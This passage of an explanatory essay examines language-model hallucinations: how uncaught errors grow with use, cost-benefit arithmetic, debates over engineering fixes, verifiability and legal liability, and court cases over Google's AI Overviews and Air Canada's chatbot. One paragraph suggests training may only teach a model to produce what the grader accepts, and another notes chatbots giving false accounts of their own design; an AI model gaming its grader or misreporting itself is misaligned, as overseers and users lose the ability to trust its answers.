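The newer model makes errors a fifth as often, but uncaught errors rise by 80%. It is used five times as much, so the total number of errors stays the same, and the whole increase comes from people catching a smaller share of them. If people still caught half of the errors, 50,000 would go uncaught, the same as before. If use had only doubled, 36,000 would go uncaught even with the weaker checking.

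The share of uncaught errors can rise without anyone becoming careless. Suppose people choose at random which answers to check, and every check catches any error in the answer. Catching half of the older model's errors then takes 500,000 checks. The same number of checks covers only 10% of the newer model's answers, which leaves 90% of its errors uncaught. The same thing would happen in an office that used the model more without adding reviewers. ArXiv's moderators face a similar problem as submissions grow.

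The newer model is still safer for an individual user, because the chance that any one answer is both wrong and uncaught falls from 5% to 1.8%. The total rises only because people use so many more answers.

#### Counting the benefits

A fair comparison also has to include the correct answers, which increase from 900,000 to 4,900,000. A simple version is:

**net benefit = right answers × benefit of each − uncaught errors × cost of each**

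The newer model gives 4,000,000 more right answers and 40,000 more uncaught errors, so it is the better choice as long as the harm from one uncaught error is less than 100 times the benefit of one right answer. The next table uses the benefit of one right answer as the unit.

| Cost of an uncaught error | Net benefit of older model | Net benefit of newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400,000 | 4,000,000 |
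| 30 | −600,000 | 2,200,000 |
| 80 | −3,100,000 | −2,300,000 |
| 150 | −6,600,000 | −8,600,000 |

If the harm from a wrong answer is 10, as might be true of cooking questions, both models are useful and the newer one is far better. At 30, only the newer model does more good than harm. At 80, the newer model does less damage than the older one, but people would be better off using neither. At 150, which might be realistic for drug doses, the newer model does more damage than the older one because people use it more.

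Like the formula for expected harm, this calculation leaves out the time people spend checking. It also treats gains and losses as if they fell on the same people, though they often don't. A lawyer who skips checking saves an hour, and the other side may pay to search for a case that doesn't exist.

Its most important simplification is that it compares each model with no answer at all. People who don't ask a chatbot may search the web, ask a pharmacist or guess, and they will sometimes be wrong too. The benefit or harm of a model's answer is the difference between how people do with it and how they would have done without it. In the Oxford trial, people who used a model were no better at choosing what to do than people who had none, and were worse at working out what was wrong, even though the models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations.

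## The dispute over what robustness work can achieve

People disagree about how to deal with the falsehoods that language models still state. Some want to find and repair failures one class at a time, as engineers do with other machines. Some philosophers think this leaves the cause in place. Other people want to make answers easier to check, or to make companies pay for false ones. A person can hold more than one of these positions.

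### Treating errors as engineering faults

Boiler engineers expect valves to fail, so they find out how they fail, limit the pressure, inspect the valves and fit a second one. Developers of language models could likewise describe the failures, have the model decline questions where it is weak, and repair or check the rest. OpenAI's 2025 article on hallucinations fits this approach. The company called hallucination a central problem that it was working to reduce, and objected to tests that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Storchan, in *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations*, a March 2026 French commentary on that article, adds that OpenAI is presenting the language model as an assistant at work, not a substitute for an encyclopedia.

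Declining to answer works best when errors follow a pattern. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong, and 40 of those errors fall among 100 questions on one topic. If the system declines that topic, users lose 60 right answers, but the share of wrong answers falls from 5% to 1.1% (10 of 900). If the errors were spread evenly across topics, declining any one topic would leave the share at 5%.

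The comparison with boilers is limited because an engineer controls what flows through a valve, while users can ask a chatbot anything, and an update can introduce failures that nobody has catalogued. A model also can't always detect which questions it should decline, as the altered surgeon riddle showed. If known failures kept disappearing from new releases but users encountered as many uncaught errors as before, that would be strong evidence against the engineering approach.

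### Indifference to truth

Three philosophers at the University of Glasgow argued in 2024 that the term "hallucination" should be replaced with "bullshit". They take the word from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech by someone who doesn't care whether what they say is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, but a student bluffing about a book they haven't read doesn't, and may get some things right by luck.

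Whether or not ChatGPT has intentions, the philosophers count its output as "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. If it has no intentions, it can't intend to tell the truth. If it has some, they come from its being designed to produce convincing, human-sounding text, whether true or not. "Hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about what one is doing. They think ChatGPT may produce this too, because its function is to pass for an ordinary conversation partner, but they accept that this claim rests on controversial views about the mind.

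If the philosophers are right, true and false answers come from the same process, and an error isn't a malfunction that engineers can find and remove. The word "hallucination" suggests that the model misperceives something and that better inputs would fix the problem. The philosophers thought attempts to supply better inputs from databases and search engines had mostly failed, because a model writes its search queries and replies in the same way as any other text.

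That part of the argument now looks too pessimistic. Their examples date from 2023, and web search has since halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on HalluHard. Indifference to truth also doesn't determine how often a device is wrong. A thermometer has no concern for truth, but a good one is accurate because its makers designed it to track temperature. Models aren't pretrained to track truth in that way, but post-training can reward right answers and penalise wrong ones. A defender of the philosophers could reply that such rewards need questions with known answers, and that training may only teach a model to produce what the grader accepts.

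If repairs leave the cause of hallucinations in place, as the philosophers argue, training a model on one kind of question should do little for others. Experiments can test this. When Damani and colleagues trained a model to state accurate confidence, its calibration also improved on unfamiliar kinds of question, which counts against the strongest version of the argument. Spracklen and colleagues did not test whether their repair for invented package names carries over to new programming tasks. The philosophers' case would be much stronger if repairs repeatedly failed to carry over to new subjects.

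### Too many claims to check

According to Storchan, about 1.8 billion people used AI in 2025, 550 to 600 million of them daily. As models take on longer and more complex tasks, their answers contain more claims. Ideally someone would check each one, but he argues that people can't keep up. He thinks models can't be fully reliable unless they can verify their own answers and reasoning, so the next advance in what AI systems can do depends on making them verifiable.

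The cost of checking can cancel the benefit of using a model at all:

**time saved = time to do the work yourself − time to use the model − number of claims × time to check each one**

Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to write a memo with 100 factual claims, and a model drafts one in a few minutes. If each claim takes six minutes to check, checking takes ten hours and the model saves her nothing. If the model puts the relevant passage of the ruling beside each claim, so that each check takes one minute, she saves more than eight hours, whereas a faster model would save her a few minutes at most.

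Storchan also notes that OpenAI's newer models rely more on search and answer fewer factual questions correctly from memory. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 such questions, GPT-5 scored 51%, GPT-5.2 scored 39% and GPT-5.4 scored 45%, even as newer models improved at software engineering. He doesn't find this surprising, since a model that can search has less need to memorise facts. But its users then depend on it to choose a good source and report it correctly, which makes checking sources more important.

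Users may not check an answer even when checking is easy. *Google haftet für Fehler von «AI Overview»*, a swissvox article on Google's AI summaries, cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which only about 1% of users clicked the source links. Most people have little reason to check an actor's age, so the study doesn't show what they would do before taking a medicine, but it does suggest that adding links is not enough. Some errors also leave users nothing to check, such as Lexis+ AI's failure to find state laws.

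An experiment could test whether people miss errors mainly because checking takes too much effort. Researchers could give two groups the same answers, some of them wrong, and show only one group the source passage beside each claim. If both groups missed the same share of errors, making answers easier to check would not be the solution.

### Making companies pay for false answers

The fourth position is that whoever offers a system should bear the cost of its errors. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, argues that American courts should hold companies accountable for the harm their chatbots cause. The main argument for this is that these companies can do more than anyone else to prevent errors, and will do more if errors cost them money.

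An early decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, a chatbot on the airline's website gave him the wrong rule for reduced bereavement fares. Under that rule, passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. A page linked in the same answer gave the correct rule, which excluded claims after travel. Air Canada refused a refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot.

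The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found the airline responsible for everything on its website. It saw no reason why customers should have to double-check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The decision rested on negligence, so a company that had taken reasonable care might have won. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, which may not have used a language model.

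#### The German rulings

In May 2026, a regional court in Munich went further than the Canadian tribunal (LG München I, 2026). When someone searched for a publisher's name with the German word for "scam", Google's AI Overview, a summary shown with the search results, began with "yes" and described subscription traps and frequent name changes. It linked the publisher to unrelated companies, though none of the cited pages did. The court ordered Google to stop spreading most of the disputed claims about the publisher and its subsidiary, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

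The court treated the overview as Google's own statement, because Google's system had weighed and combined the sources in its own words. Under the German rule it applied, the publishers didn't have to prove that Google was at fault. Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI output blindly. The court replied that a party is normally still liable for a statement even if readers could disprove it through further research. It added that the overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

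The judges also thought the law would have a gap if Google were not liable, because the publishers could not sue the linked websites over a false connection those websites had never made. But the court granted only an interim injunction, without damages. It left open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, as the publishers had done in February.

Google told Xpert.Digital that the German case concerned "specific and narrowly defined errors" and that it would appeal (*When AI commits character assassination*, 2026). The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) quotes Google repeating that "people can dig deeper and verify". In his newsletter piece *Google liable for hallucinations*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised language models, called the ruling "potentially huge", especially if other countries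 follow it.

Google later settled the case before a higher court could rule, according to Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*. The article also describes a 24 September 2026 order in which a court in Aachen adopted the Munich reasoning. A doctor had left his post as chief physician, and when people searched for the reason, Google's AI Mode attributed a serious criminal allegation to him. The proceedings were real but involved another man, who had also been a university professor. The doctor sent Google a detailed explanation in late August, and in mid-September Google told him it would take no action. The court issued its order without first hearing Google, which can still challenge it.

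In June, a Berlin court took a different view, treating AI Overviews as a new format for search results rather than Google's own statements. A perfume company had objected to overviews that named its brands beside links to cheaper imitations, but the court found no trademark infringement. Because the summary in that case accurately repeated what other websites had written, the rulings' outcomes are easier to reconcile than their reasoning.

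#### Cases in the United States

American cases are at an earlier stage. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July a Delaware judge allowed Robby Starbuck's case against Google to proceed. Starbuck says that Google's former chatbot, Bard, produced false accusations of sexual assault against him. The judge has not decided whether Google is liable.

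A public figure who sues for defamation in the United States generally has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This is hard to prove when a program wrote the statement. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) highlights Starbuck's unusual attempt to do so in his case against Google. Starbuck claims that the company deliberately built a bias against him into its model, and says he learned this from the chatbot. The judge called the theory sensational but declined to reject it before the parties had exchanged evidence. A chatbot's account of its own design is weak evidence, since models also produce false statements about themselves.

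Courts may soon have to consider physical harm too. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a California suit in which a man alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs).

#### What liability can change

A company has a financial reason to prevent errors only if it expects to pay for them. Suppose a check would cost €200,000 a year and prevent 1,000 errors that each cost someone €500. The check is worth having because it prevents €500,000 of harm. But if only one victim in ten claims compensation, the company saves €50,000. More than 40% of victims would have to claim before the check saved the company more than it cost. Moffatt spent over a year pursuing a claim of C$880, and many people would have given up.

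Liability can also make companies too cautious. A company that must pay damages for wrong answers may withdraw a useful feature if correct answers earn it little. Google told the Munich court that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, but it offered no evidence. Researchers could compare countries where companies are liable with countries where they are not. If liable companies only added disclaimers and their error rates fell no faster than those of other companies, the main argument for liability would fail.

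### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement is about whether the remaining errors are predictable. Most of the best agent's failures in the Princeton tests would probably recur, but many of the failures that Huang and colleagues collected fitted no pattern.

The German cases show that it can be possible to predict a kind of error without knowing whom it will affect next. In what Search Engine Journal calls "entity conflation", a system retrieves documents that match a name and details such as a job or a city, then combines facts about two different people or companies into one account. After the publishers complained to Google, new overviews included a warning not to confuse the publishers with the dubious company. Months later, AI Mode mixed up two professors, so correcting one answer had evidently not removed the failure mode. Google could test for it systematically by searching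 for many pairs of people with similar names and careers.

A catalogue of known failure modes can include most errors and still miss most of the harm. Suppose a system makes 100 uncaught errors a month. Ninety belong to known failure modes and cost €10 each, while the other ten are unfamiliar and cost €1,000 each. Repairing all the known failures removes 90% of the errors but only about 8% of the harm (€900 of €10,900). If the expensive errors are the known ones, the same repairs remove nearly all of the harm. To find out which case is closer to its own, an organisation has to record what its errors cost as well as how many it finds.

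Whether better models make people careless is also an empirical question, and it matters most where people now catch most errors. If a new model makes half as many errors in the same number of answers, uncaught errors rise only if the share that people miss more than doubles. An editor who misses 10% of errors could easily start to miss 30%, which would increase uncaught errors by half. ArXiv's moderators already miss about 79% of invented references, so even if they missed every one, halving the number of invented references would cut the number that get through by more than a third.

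Data could show whether holding companies liable reduces errors, but not whether it is fair for a company to pay for an error that a user could have caught. The Canadian tribunal and the Munich court both rejected the idea that people must check a company's statements. A court might rule differently if a lawyer had ignored a clear warning and cited invented cases in a filing.

People can also agree on every number and still disagree about whether to use a system. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is wrong and uncaught. If each such error costs an airline C$650, the average cost is 65 cents per answer, which may well be less than a phone call with staff costs. A hospital could reasonably reject the same rate for drug doses. Better measurements would help both organisations estimate their risk, but wouldn't tell them how much risk is acceptable.

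This is harder to decide when the person harmed isn't the user. Someone who uses a free search tool may accept occasional errors in return for convenience. The doctor in Aachen had no such choice, because other people made the searches that put his reputation at risk.
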